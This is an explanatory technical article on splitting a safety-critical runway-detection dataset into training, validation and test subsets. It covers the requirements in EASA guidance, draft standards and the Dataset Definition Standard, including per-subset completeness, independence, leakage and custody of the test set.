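# Splitting a Safety-Critical Detection Dataset into Training, Validation and Test Sets That Each Meet the Specification

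## The three subsets and the data specification

Dataset splitting divides a collection of labelled examples into a training set for teaching a machine-learning model, a validation set for tuning it, and a test set for measuring the finished model's performance. For many purposes, developers shuffle the examples and split them in fixed proportions, but a model that finds runways, railway signals or pedestrians in camera images needs a more careful split. Authorities that certify such a system want evidence about the data as well as the model. A written specification states which conditions the images must cover, in what proportions, and how distinct the test images must be from the training images. These requirements apply to each subset, and one subset can fail them even when the dataset as a whole meets them.

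### What a detector outputs

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it has found. Each box has a class label, such as "runway", and a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the model's confidence. The developers choose a score threshold, and the system discards every box below it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more runways but also raises more false alarms. Highways are a likely source of false alarms, according to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), because their shape and clear edges resemble those of a runway, and the markings that would tell the two apart are invisible from far away.

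An evaluator checks a detector's box by comparing it with the box an annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 by 50 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right and 5 too low. The boxes share 90 × 45 = 4,050 pixels and together cover 5,950, so the IoU is 0.68. That meets the common requirement of 0.5 but not a stricter one of 0.75. The evaluator counts a miss for each runway without a matching box, and a false alarm for each box that matches no runway or repeats a match already made.

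IoU may be the wrong criterion for landing an aircraft. In the design of Cappi and colleagues, the system crops the image to the box, a second stage looks for the four corners of the runway in the crop, and a conventional algorithm computes the aircraft's position from the corners. Together these stages form the ML constituent, the part of a system that contains one or more machine-learning models and is assured by developers as a unit. An acceptable box must therefore include the complete runway with a margin of x pixels on each side, where x is still to be fixed. The shifted box above fails because it cuts off a strip of runway, although its IoU is 0.68. A box of 200 by 100 pixels around the same runway contains all of it with space around it, but has an IoU of only 0.25.

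Under either criterion, the main result is an average over a set of images, so it depends on which images are in the set. For example, a detector that misses 2% of runways by day and 20% on rainy nights would have a miss rate of about 2% on a test set with no rainy nights.

### What each subset is for

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training set. Developers then train several versions and compare them on the validation set to choose the other settings, such as the number of layers in the network, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the score threshold. They run the chosen version on the test set to estimate how it will perform on new images. For example, the 2025 paper *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments* divides the images for a racing car's detector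 70/20/10, uses the validation set to search for good settings and reserves the test set for the final evaluation.

The validation result cannot also serve as the final result, because the developers used it to choose the detector. Suppose 20 detectors each have a true miss rate of 5% on runways, and an engineer compares them on 1,800 unrelated images. Their measured miss rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. If the detectors make errors independently, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 4%, one point below the true rate. Real detectors tend to fail on many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller but does not eliminate it.

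The test images can also influence the model if developers respond to a poor test result by improving the data or the training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that this may invalidate the test set and force the developers to create a new one.

The subsets may also differ in composition on purpose. To measure performance in service, the test set should follow the operational distribution, the proportions in which conditions are expected to occur in service. The training set does not have to follow this distribution. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) allows developers to over-represent difficult, critical or especially informative situations in training, and to use extra tests for hard cases in addition to the main test. A subset in which rare or difficult conditions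 are deliberately more common than in service is called an enriched set.

### An invented runway dataset

The examples from here on use an invented dataset. A camera in the nose of an aircraft has taken 12,000 images during 600 landing approaches, 20 images per approach, at 60 runways. Each image comes with a record of the distance to the runway, the light and the weather. The developers want to split the images 70/15/15, with 8,400 for training, 1,800 for validation and 1,800 for testing. The dataset includes 200 images taken at night in rain, from 10 approaches at 4 runways. The specification requires at least 30 of these images in the test set.

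### The terms of a specification

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system is designed to work, written as parameters with ranges and, where applicable, distributions. For a landing system, Cappi and colleagues use six geometric parameters, including the distance along the approach, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), and the sideways angle to the runway's centreline, up to 4 degrees either way. Parameters can also constrain one another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give the example of landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. They separate the list of parameters and ranges from the relations between them, and consider the relations harder to write down in advance.

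What counts as a gap in the data depends on the ODD. Cappi and colleagues at first limited theirs to clear daylight because their image generator could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. A dataset for that ODD does not need rainy nights, but their absence would be a defect in a dataset for the invented system, which is meant to land at night in rain.

A data quality requirement (DQR) is a checkable requirement on a dataset or a subset, such as a range to cover, a distribution to match, a minimum count or a limit on labelling error. For example, a DQR might require at least 30 images of rain at night in the test set. "A good variety of weather" is too vague to check, so it can't be a DQR. The specification consists of all the DQRs, including any that differ between the three subsets.

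A cell is one combination of parameter values, such as night with rain. Christensen and colleagues show how to define almost the same cell numerically, as a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. If a specification divided each of the six landing parameters into four bands, it would have 4,096 cells, about one for every three images in the invented dataset. A specification therefore has to select the combinations that matter.

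Completeness is the extent to which the data cover the ODD, including the required combinations of conditions. One check EASA suggests is to divide the parameter space into cells, one for each combination, and count the images in each. A runway dataset with many images of rain by day but none of rain at night is incomplete if the specification requires rain at night.

To be representative, the data must cover the full range of each ODD parameter in the proportions that the specification prescribes. If the specification calls for a tenth of the images to be taken at night, a set with a single night image is not representative, and neither is a set with half its images at night. The right proportions may depend on the place, since the weather in Toulouse differs from the weather in Montreal. Because this requirement applies to each parameter separately, a test set can have the correct shares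 of night images and rain images and still contain no images of rainy nights. If the combination matters, the specification must include a requirement for it.

Subsets are independent when none contains information about the particular images in another. Guidance documents differ in how strictly they define independence. Putting the same photograph in both the training set and the test set clearly violates it. Two frames taken a few seconds apart on one approach are different files with nearly the same content. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, lists this case as a lack of independence. Two approaches to the same runway on different days are harder to judge, because the markings and surroundings are the same but the light and the aircraft's path differ. If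 information about test images reaches training or tuning, which is called leakage, the test result is too favourable.

The remedy is to split by group. A group is a set of related images that must stay in one subset, such as all 20 images of one approach or all images of one runway. *Beyond Features* (2025), a study of predicting road users' movements, does this with driving data by assigning each continuous recording whole to one subset before cutting the recordings into 11-second scenarios. It also balances the subsets between Germany and the United States and between town and country.

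Grouping also explains why a large number of images can provide little evidence. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the validation part has 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* divides these by scene, and its two larger parts have 68 and 67 scenes, with rain in only 9 to 12 scenes in each. The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give the same statistical precision as a set of correlated ones. If the 20 images of each invented approach were exact copies, and the approaches were unrelated, the effective sample size of the 12,000 images would be 600. The images within an approach do differ, which raises that number, but approaches to the same runway also resemble one another, which lowers it.

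### Validation set and data validation

"Validation" has another meaning in systems engineering, and this field uses both. The validation set is the subset used to tune and select models. Data validation, as Cappi and colleagues describe it for aviation, checks that the ODD and its DQRs are correct and complete for what the system is supposed to do. This check involves no tuning and covers the requirements for all three subsets. The emphasis is slightly different for road vehicles. In the dataset process of ISO/PAS 8800, as *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it, validation confirms that the dataset itself suits its intended use.

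For the invented dataset, data validation means checking whether night with rain belongs in the ODD and whether 30 test images are enough for it. Data verification means taking the requirement as given and counting the images. The validation set is the 1,800 images the engineers use to compare their models. The same confusion arises outside transport. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, complained in its comments on proposed rules for AI in medicine manufacturing that the word "validation" may lead readers to think of the validation data set.

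### How the whole can pass and a subset fail

Many requirements are totals. The worked case in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, for instance, includes a requirement for 10,000 fully annotated images. A total specifies how many images to collect, but not how to divide them among the three subsets.

The invented dataset has 200 images of night with rain, and the test set needs only its proportional share of 15%, or 30 images. But if all four runways in those images go to the training set, the test set has none, even though the dataset as a whole still has 200. The detector could then miss every runway on a rainy night without any change in its test result. If all four runways go to the test set instead, the detector trains without any such images, and a poor result reflects the split as much as the model. A validation set without them causes a less obvious problem, because the engineers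 choose the score threshold on easier images and may set it too high for a runway that shows faintly through rain. This is why EASA wants attention to completeness and representativeness in each of the three sets.

Keeping the subsets independent makes the requirement harder to meet. Developers who assign images individually have 200 to distribute and could easily give the test set its 30, but frames from the same approach would then appear in both the training and test sets. If they keep all the images from each approach together, they have 10 groups to divide among the three subsets, or 4 if they keep all the images from each runway together.

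## Where the split falls in a certified data-management process

Developers make many of the decisions that constrain a split long before they split the data. They decide in the requirements whether two approaches to the same runway count as related, and their flight schedule determines how many runways they photograph on rainy nights. After the split, they need records that let an auditor reconstruct it, and they must keep the test images away from the people training the model. Aviation has the most detailed version of this sequence.

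### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers develop conventional aircraft systems using a V-shaped process. They work down one side from requirements to design and code, then up the other side through tests that compare the product with each level of requirements. This works because they can trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this with a trained model because the training algorithm, rather than a person, produces the detailed design, as the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE explain in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

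EASA therefore puts two Vs side by side to make a W. In the first, the developers capture requirements, manage the data, plan the training, train the model and test it. In the second, they convert the trained model into the inference model, which is the software or hardware that will fly, and test that. Finally, they confirm that they completed every data and learning step, and they verify the requirements of the whole ML constituent.

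The split, which EASA calls data allocation, is the last step of data management, on the way down the first V. The test set has at least two planned uses after that, first on the trained model and later on the inference model. EASA suggests running both models on the same test set and getting the same results as one way to show that conversion has not altered the model. The second run is harmless if engineers only compare the results. But if the converted detector misses more runways and they adjust the conversion until the extra misses disappear, they are tuning on the test set.

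EASA also asks for a late check of the data, which developers can start early but cannot finish until the inference model has passed its tests on the target hardware. They review the ODD again and check whether all three subsets meet their requirements and whether the test set covers the whole ODD. Developers can therefore discover a gap in the test set after they have trained, converted and tested the model. Fixing it may then require a new split, new training and new testing.

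### The status of the rules in October 2026

The W-shaped process is guidance, not a general regulation, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a document agreed for that project. The second issue of EASA's concept paper dates from March 2024, according to an EASA paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue and asked for comments by 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, according to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026).

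The regulation is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would carry the general framework into the rules for individual areas of aviation, but it had not appeared by September either.

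The NPA has not yet changed any binding requirements for data subsets. Developers now settle project by project how to show that their data are adequate. If EASA adopts the NPA, they would have common specifications to meet. Article 10 of the AI Act lets developers meet some data requirements across a combination of datasets, whereas EASA's concept paper calls for attention to each subset.

The industry standard is also a draft. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, its American partner, calls it ARP6983. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside reviewers to comment until mid-September. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.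 A companion volume on use cases has a target of June 2027.

In the August 2025 draft, the committee starts data work from system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. It varies the objectives according to how a failure would affect safety. It counts the data processing a model needs in service as part of the ML constituent. For a runway detector, this would include any cropping or resizing of camera images, so the developers would have to prepare all three subsets to match the processing on the aircraft.

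The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Developers of a landing system at level A or B could not use the standard.

### From requirements to prepared images

In the first step, developers write the DQRs, including how independent the three subsets must be, and subject-matter experts check the ODD parameters behind them. The split's constraints come from this step. The record is a numbered list that links each requirement to its ODD parameters. In the invented dataset, the requirement for 30 test images of night with rain is linked to light and precipitation.

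Next, the developers identify sources and collect images. A program can keep each runway in one subset only if someone recorded the runway, so the developers should record every image's origin, time, position and approach number. If the images come from an outside supplier, EASA allows the developers to treat a later stage as the origin, provided that they explain how the source was managed before then. Cappi and colleagues recommend storing the originals from each source separately, and using configuration management when images arrive in several batches, since each batch may lead to a different model.

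Annotators then draw the boxes. They also find images that even an expert can't label with confidence, and if the developers exclude these, a rare cell may shrink before the split begins. Cappi and colleagues want each label traceable to the person who made it. They also recommend giving images to annotators at random, because similar images are usually stored next to each other. Random assignment also helps the split. If one annotator labels every rainy-night image and draws the boxes too tight, the error will affect that cell in all three subsets, and comparing the subsets will not reveal it.

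Preparing the data before splitting it can leak information between the training, validation and test sets. Developers may cut large images into patches, or add rotated and flipped copies to fill gaps. Patches and copies must go to the same set as the original image, so the preparation software has to record which image each new file came from. Developers may also scale the pixel values, commonly by subtracting the dataset's average brightness from each pixel and dividing by the standard deviation. If they calculate those two numbers from all 12,000 images, the test images influence the training inputs. They should calculate both numbers from the training set after the split and apply them unchanged to the validation and test sets.

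Cleaning the data after the split can also cause a set to fail its specification. Suppose the invented test set contains exactly 30 images of night with rain, and an engineer deletes two because they are too blurred. The test set now fails its specification, although the allocation was correct. EASA asks for a mechanism that keeps the data meeting the DQRs after any transformation, which here means recounting the images after every deletion.

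### Allocating, verifying and freezing the subsets

The allocation program reads the prepared list of images and writes three lists. The engineers then check each list against its own requirements and check whether any group appears in more than one list. EASA wants every operation between the source data and the finished datasets to be reproducible. It also asks developers to manage the collected data, the three subsets and the tools that transformed the data as configuration items, so each has an identified version and nobody changes it without approval. The JARVIS project (2026), which built three digital assistants for European aviation, also stresses version control in its white paper on creating datasets.

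Freezing the subsets means fixing those versions before training starts. For the invented dataset, the records might look like this:

| Record | Invented content | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File list | 12,000 rows giving image, subset, runway and approach | No runway appears in two subsets |
| Hashes | One for each image and label file, and one for the list | Nobody has altered or swapped a file |
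| Allocation settings | Program version 1.4, random seed 2718, order of the input list | A second run produces the same three lists |
| ODD trace | Distance, light and weather for each image | The test set has 30 images of night with rain |
| Change log | Each removal or move, with its author and reason | No one moved difficult images out of the test set |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Cappi and colleagues suggest using hashes to protect a dataset's integrity, and they want a further check whenever the data go to another organisation. The random seed, which is the starting number for the program's random choices, is not enough by itself to reproduce the split, because the same seed can give a different result if the images arrive in another order or a software library changes. The list of files in each set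 is therefore a safer record of the split, though the seed helps show how it was made.

Cappi and colleagues also require developers to be able to restore or regenerate any data they used to train or test a model. Aircraft systems can stay in service long after approval. If a runway detector fails in service, investigators will want to know whether its training set contained similar scenes, and they can't find out if developers have kept only a later version that was cleaned and extended.

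Training adds a record of which training set version produced each model, along with the error curves and validation results. Testing adds the score and the test set version. A useful test log would also count every earlier run on the same images, including failures.

### Three documents for one dataset

In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues propose a way to organise the requirements and checks. Their example is a camera system that reads light signals for trains. Signalling has the highest railway safety level. They equate this roughly with level A in aviation, which is two levels above the limit in the first issue of ED-324.

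The material is divided into three documents. The Dataset Definition Standard contains general recommendations for any machine-learning dataset, about 50 in its first version. The Dataset Requirement Specification adapts these to one application and adds the requirements that come from the system. The Dataset Verification Plan gives a procedure for checking each requirement, either as a program or as instructions for an inspector.

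A rule about the split would become more specific from the general standard to the specification to the plan. The standard requires that the training and test sets do not overlap. For the invented dataset, the specification could require that all images of a runway belong to the same subset. The plan would then specify a check that compares the runway names in the three file lists and fails the split if any name appears in more than one list. With only the general rule, two engineers could disagree about whether the sets overlap because one compared files and the other compared runways.

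Picard and colleagues divide the work among three kinds of expert. The application expert knows the operating conditions and is responsible for representativeness. The acquisition expert knows how the camera and its mounting affect an image, and the machine-learning expert keeps related frames in the same set. To find the conditions that matter, the experts follow the light from the signal to the sensor and list whatever could change the image, such as rain, the tilt of the track or the vibration of the camera. The list remains uncertain because a condition that makes no difference to a train driver may still affect a model that has not yet been built.

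They insist on writing the verification plan before creating the dataset, because a check may need information that training does not. Their example is the sun's elevation. A program calculates the elevation from each image's time and GPS position, counts the images in each band and compares the counts with the histogram in the specification. This check is impossible if the camera did not save the time and position.

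The program in this example runs over the whole dataset, so a verifier of a split would have to run it three times, possibly with a different histogram for each subset. Its acceptance rule is also ambiguous. The error in each band must not exceed 10%, which could mean a tenth of the prescribed number or ten percentage points. Suppose a band should contain 8% of the hypothetical 1,800-image test set, or 144 images. Anything from 130 to 158 images would pass on the first reading, but even an empty band would pass on the second.

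### Custody of the test set

Cappi and colleagues say that the test set must stay secret until the model has been fully validated, meaning the developers have finished choosing and tuning it. They call for controlled communication between the team that assembles the training set and the one that assembles the test set. The test team decides how much it can tell the training team without biasing the test.

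These rules are easiest to follow when two teams collect separate data, because dividing a single collection requires somebody to see all of it. In that case, a sensible arrangement is for a data manager outside the training team to run the allocation, give the developers two of the three lists and block their access to the rest. Cappi and colleagues recommend granting access according to each person's role. But if the developers spend a month looking through all 12,000 images before the split, they may design the detector around scenes that later appear in the test, and restricting access afterwards would not undo that.

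Label checking needs a similar barrier. Cappi and colleagues describe a common practice of reviewing labels only where the model performs worst, to save effort. This is reasonable for a training set, but on a test set it biases the score, because reviewers correct the wrong labels that counted against the detector and leave those that made its mistakes look correct. It is safer to check the test labels before the test, or to check a random sample afterwards.

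Cappi and colleagues give no figure for how much the testers may reveal, but a standard statistical bound gives a rough idea. Suppose the test images are independent and each shows one runway. For m models chosen without looking at the n test images, the chance that any model's true miss rate exceeds its measured one by more than ε is at most m·exp(−2nε²). For one model, 1,800 images and 95% confidence, ε is 2.9 percentage points.

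Suppose the developers submit a model, get the result, change the model and try again until they pass, up to ten times. If the only result they can get before a retry is "fail", every retry follows the same answer, so only ten models are possible and m is 10. If each result can take many values, each value can lead to a different next model, and the margin has to cover every model the developers might have built.

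| What developers learn from each failed test | Margin after up to ten tests |
| --- | --- |
| Only that the model failed | 3.8 points |
| Which of 40 conditions had the worst result | 10.0 points |
| The exact number of missed runways | 14.0 points |
| Which images the detector missed | More than 100 points, so no guarantee |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. The invented images are also correlated, which makes the real guarantees weaker than those in the table. The ordering is still useful. Telling developers only that a model failed uses up very little of the test set, whereas giving them a folder of failed images can use it up in one delivery. Unfortunately, those images are what they most need to repair the detector.

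### Evidence on repeated testing

These margins help to explain EASA's warning about reworking the data or the training after a poor test. The next model depends on the old test images even though it never trained on them. EASA says only that such an iteration "may" invalidate the set. For example, if the test software had read the box coordinates in the wrong order, the team could fix the software and rerun the same model without learning anything from the images.

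Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how bad the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label and kept those whose apparent relationship to it agreed in both sets. With 500 variables, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data.

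Their remedy is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the training and held-out results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of such answers. In the same experiment, it reported accuracy close to 50%. For a runway detector, this algorithm would suit the validation set, where the developers expect to compare many models. It is less suitable for the final test, because the noise makes the result less precise and the guarantee assumes independent examples.

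Evidence from real benchmarks is more reassuring about the damage EASA fears. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had reused for nearly a decade, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but they ranked in almost the same order, and those that had gained most on the old test also gained most on the new one. If researchers had fitted their models to the old images, later models' gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

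Later work supports them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in how the team had matched the difficulty of old and new images explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organisers rank them on a hidden part. They found little sign of substantial overfitting to the first part.

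A certified component is a harder case than these benchmarks. The benchmark studies mainly show that a reused test still ranks models correctly, but an authority needs to know whether the miss rate is below a limit, and even a remaining gap of 3.6 points could decide that. The ImageNet test set also had 50,000 images, while the deciding cell in the invented case has 30. A safety team studies individual failures and repairs them, which ties the next model more closely to the test images than a single public score does. EASA's caution therefore seems right for this use, even though typical benchmark results have held up after years of reuse.

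### Replacing a spent test set

A fresh test set removes the dependence on the old images, but repeated attempts still increase the chance of a lucky pass. Suppose the invented detector may miss at most 3 of the 30 runways on rainy nights, and its true miss rate there is 20%. It then has a 12% chance of passing. If the developers make five attempts using detectors with the same miss rate, each on 30 new and independent images, the chance that at least one passes is 48%. An authority that sees only the successful test can't tell it from a pass at the first attempt, so the log should include every failed test, even those on retired sets.

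The replacement must meet the same specification as the original, which is difficult. Recht and colleagues followed a published procedure and still obtained harder images. A team that flies again a year later could be flying in a different season or with a cleaner lens, and would not know whether a lower score came from the detector or the data.

One way around this is to prepare the replacement at the first split. The data manager draws two test sets from the same collection by the same method, seals one, and opens it only if the first is used up. This leaves fewer images for the other subsets. In the invented dataset, rainy-night images would again be in short supply. If every runway must stay in one subset, the four runways allow one each for training, validation, the first test set and the reserve. Even that works only if both test runways have at least two approaches, because a single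 approach gives 20 images and the requirement is 30. A second failure would require more flights in the rain.

The developers can move the spent images into the training or validation set, where they may be especially useful because they contain known failures. This changes that set's composition, so the engineers have to verify the set again and freeze a new version. Any sealed reserve must also share no runways with the moved images.

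## What guidance requires of each subset

Developers write most of the specification that an original or replacement test set must meet. EASA's Level 1 & 2 guidance asks applicants, in Objective DA-04, to state their own requirements for completeness, representativeness, annotation and the independence of the three subsets. EASA also suggests ways to meet its objectives, which it calls "anticipated means of compliance". The Dataset Definition Standard (Cappi et al.) gives more direct rules but also leaves most of the values open.

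The table compares the two. The EASA entries come from the second issue of its concept paper, and the proposed third issue may change them.

| Property | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | EASA: cover the ODD as far as the DQRs specify. Cappi and colleagues: cover as much of the operating domain as possible | Same as training | EASA: cover the whole ODD, with a final check late in the project |
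| Representativeness | EASA: follow the right distribution. Cappi and colleagues: may over-represent hard or critical cases | EASA: follow the right distribution. Cappi and colleagues: no strict match needed | Cappi and colleagues: operational proportions, plus extra tests for hard cases |
| Independence | Both: independent of the other two sets | Both: independent of the other two sets | Both: strictest here. Cappi and colleagues: no near-copies of training images |
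| Label accuracy | EASA: meet the DQRs. Cappi and colleagues: experts check a sample | Same as training | Same as training |
| Size | No figure | No figure | Cappi and colleagues: a formula based on the error rate and confidence level |

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the data differently in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. Developers build the model with development data, which includes both the training and validation sets, and check it with internal test data. The finished model is then tested on verification data that the developers have not seen. If the developers change the model after seeing the internal test result, the internal test data becomes another validation set, and only the verification data can serve as the test set. A team that follows both AMLAS and EASA therefore needs four subsets, which in the invented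 dataset would leave one rainy-night runway for each.

### Completeness in each subset

EASA defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the ODD, and the DQRs determine what is sufficient. EASA expects developers to assess this case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) gives a stricter interpretation, under which EASA requires evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps. If the specification divides the six landing parameters into 4,096 cells, the 1,800 test images in the invented dataset will leave more than half of them empty.

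EASA's Objective LM-16 suggests a more manageable target. Before developers close the verification of a trained model, they should confirm that they have evaluated its performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters make 15 pairs. With four bands per parameter, each pair has 16 combinations, so there are 240 in total. Each image belongs to one combination in every pair, so 1,800 evenly spread images would put about 112 in each combination. Real images are less evenly spread, and EASA doesn't specify whether every combination of bands must appear. A rule requiring every combination would catch a test set with no rainy nights, because light and weather are a pair, but it would miss one whose rainy-night images all come from close to the runway, since that gap involves three parameters.

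The completeness requirement for the validation set is harder to apply when the set isn't fixed. EASA allows developers to compare types of model by k-fold sampling, in which they divide their development images into k parts and use each part in turn for validation. If they use five parts and keep all images of a runway in the same part, the four runways with rainy-night images can't supply all five, so at least one round of validation includes no rainy nights. The specification should state whether its requirements apply to every part or only to the set that developers use for the final choice of model.

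Developers can fill gaps with altered or synthetic images, but EASA prefers real images for testing. It accepts synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, is stricter. Its text on AI in medicine manufacturing recommends against generating test data with generative AI and asks for a full justification if this is done. Rainy nights are an ordinary part of the invented ODD, so it is unclear from EASA's example whether simulated images of them could count towards the required 30. The developers could avoid the question by requiring 30 real images and reporting the result on simulated images separately.

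### Label accuracy in each subset

EASA asks for special attention to the labels that serve as ground truth, and Cappi and colleagues ask experts to check a representative sample, but neither sets a different standard of label accuracy for each subset. A few wrong boxes among thousands in the training set may make little difference to the detector, while a wrong box in the test set can directly change the score. If a detector misses 1% of runways and another 1% of the test boxes are in the wrong place, its measured miss rate could be 2%.

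A representative sample of the whole dataset may also contain very few of the images that matter most. Suppose experts check 600 of the 12,000 images in the invented dataset. On average, the sample will include 90 test images, but only one or two of the 30 test images of rainy nights. If all 30 were labelled wrongly, the experts might find only two errors. It would be safer to check every label in the small cells of the test set and to sample the rest.

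For test data, PIC/S suggests independent verification by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The nearest equivalent for a runway would be to calculate where its surveyed corners should appear in the image, using the camera's recorded position and angle. This check would not depend on how well a person can see the runway through rain.

### Should all three subsets have the same distribution?

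The case for one distribution comes from statistical theory. EASA defines generalisation as the ability to perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. It also asks applicants to bound the difference between the errors measured in development and those expected in service. The usual bounds assume that development and operational data come from the same distribution. If rainy nights are 2% of landings but 20% of the training images, the detector's average training error gives them ten times the weight they have in service.

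Developers have a practical reason to train on more rainy-night images than a proportional split provides. In the invented example, such a split puts only 140 of them among the 8,400 training images. An ordinary training algorithm gives each image the same weight, so it can reduce the total error more by improving slightly on the other 8,260 than by learning to find runways on rainy nights. Adding rainy-night images would give them more influence on training. Cappi and colleagues allow such enrichment, and give take-off and landing as examples of critical situations that may deserve it.

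EASA's wording leaves some doubt about whether the agency accepts such a training set. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes EASA's criterion as sampling from the distribution *prescribed* for the input space. On that reading, an enriched training set passes if the DQRs prescribe the enrichment. But an enriched training set does not fit the definition of a representative dataset in EASA's glossary, which requires the dataset's key characteristics to have a distribution similar to that of the *actual* inputs in the intended application.

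The methods EASA suggests also conflict. One way to look for gaps is to reduce the images to points on a two- or three-dimensional plot, which EASA expects the points to fill evenly. It advises developers to thin out dense clusters or add images elsewhere. If they did this until the dataset had equal numbers of images from dry days, rainy days, dry nights and rainy nights, rainy nights would make up 25% of the images, 15 times their share of the invented dataset. The set would look complete on the plot but fail a test against the operational distribution. The best course for developers is to prescribe a distribution for each subset, explain any difference, and agree this with the authority before collecting the images.

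The choice matters most for the validation set because it can determine which detector goes into service. Suppose the developers are choosing between two detectors, and rainy nights account for 1.7% of landings, the same share as in the dataset.

| Detector | Miss rate on rainy nights | Miss rate otherwise | Overall, with 1.7% rainy nights | Overall, with 10% rainy nights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
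| A | 30% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| B | 10% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Detector A scores better on a validation set with operational proportions, but detector B scores better if the developers enrich the set until rainy nights make up 10% of the images. Neither result is a statistical error, because detector A misses fewer runways in total, while detector B misses far fewer on rainy nights, when pilots may need it most.

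Risk weighting makes that judgement explicit. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 grades hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well they can control it. Developers could apply the same thinking to data by giving more images or more weight to conditions in which an error is more dangerous. In the example above, detector B becomes the better choice once a miss on a rainy night counts about one and a half times as much as any other miss. However, the weights are hard to justify. A risk-weighted score is also not a miss rate, so an authority can't compare it with a limit on how often the detector may fail. Risk weighting is therefore better suited to training and choosing a model than to the main test result.

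There is less disagreement about the test set, which should follow the operational distribution. Like Cappi and colleagues, EASA provides for additional hard cases, such as those at the edges of the ODD or in snow and fog. But operational proportions can conflict with a minimum count. The invented dataset only just avoids this, because the proportional share of rainy nights in 1,800 test images is exactly the required 30. For a condition that occurs in one landing in a thousand, a proportional test set would need 30,000 images to include 30 examples.

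Developers can often resolve this by enriching the test set and correcting the average afterwards. Suppose the invented test set has 300 rainy-night images and 1,500 others. Detector B would miss about 2.9% of the runways. If the developers weight its miss rates for the two groups by their operational shares, the average returns to 1.6%, and they have ten times as many images to measure the rainy-night miss rate. This works only if they know the operational shares and if the images in each cell resemble those in service. EASA warns that nobody can list every possible background to an image, so a set with the right mix of weather could still have unrepresentative scenery, which weighting by weather would not correct.

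### How separate must the subsets be?

For safety-related applications, EASA wants developers to allocate the test set independently, which it explains as having "no common data point" with the training and validation sets. This is EASA's most concrete rule on independence, but also its weakest, because consecutive frames from one approach count as different data points and can go in different subsets. If the invented developers shuffled all 12,000 images before splitting them, the subsets would have no data point in common, yet for each test image, an average of 13 of the other 19 images from the same approach would be in the training set.

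Under the stricter definition in EASA's glossary, two datasets are independent when they share no data *and* have "a certain level of statistical independence". In a note to Objective DA-04, EASA says it expects strict application of this definition when the ML constituent is highly critical. Developers of a landing system therefore can't establish independence just by showing that the datasets share no files. However, EASA does not specify what level of statistical independence is enough or which relationships between images would violate it.

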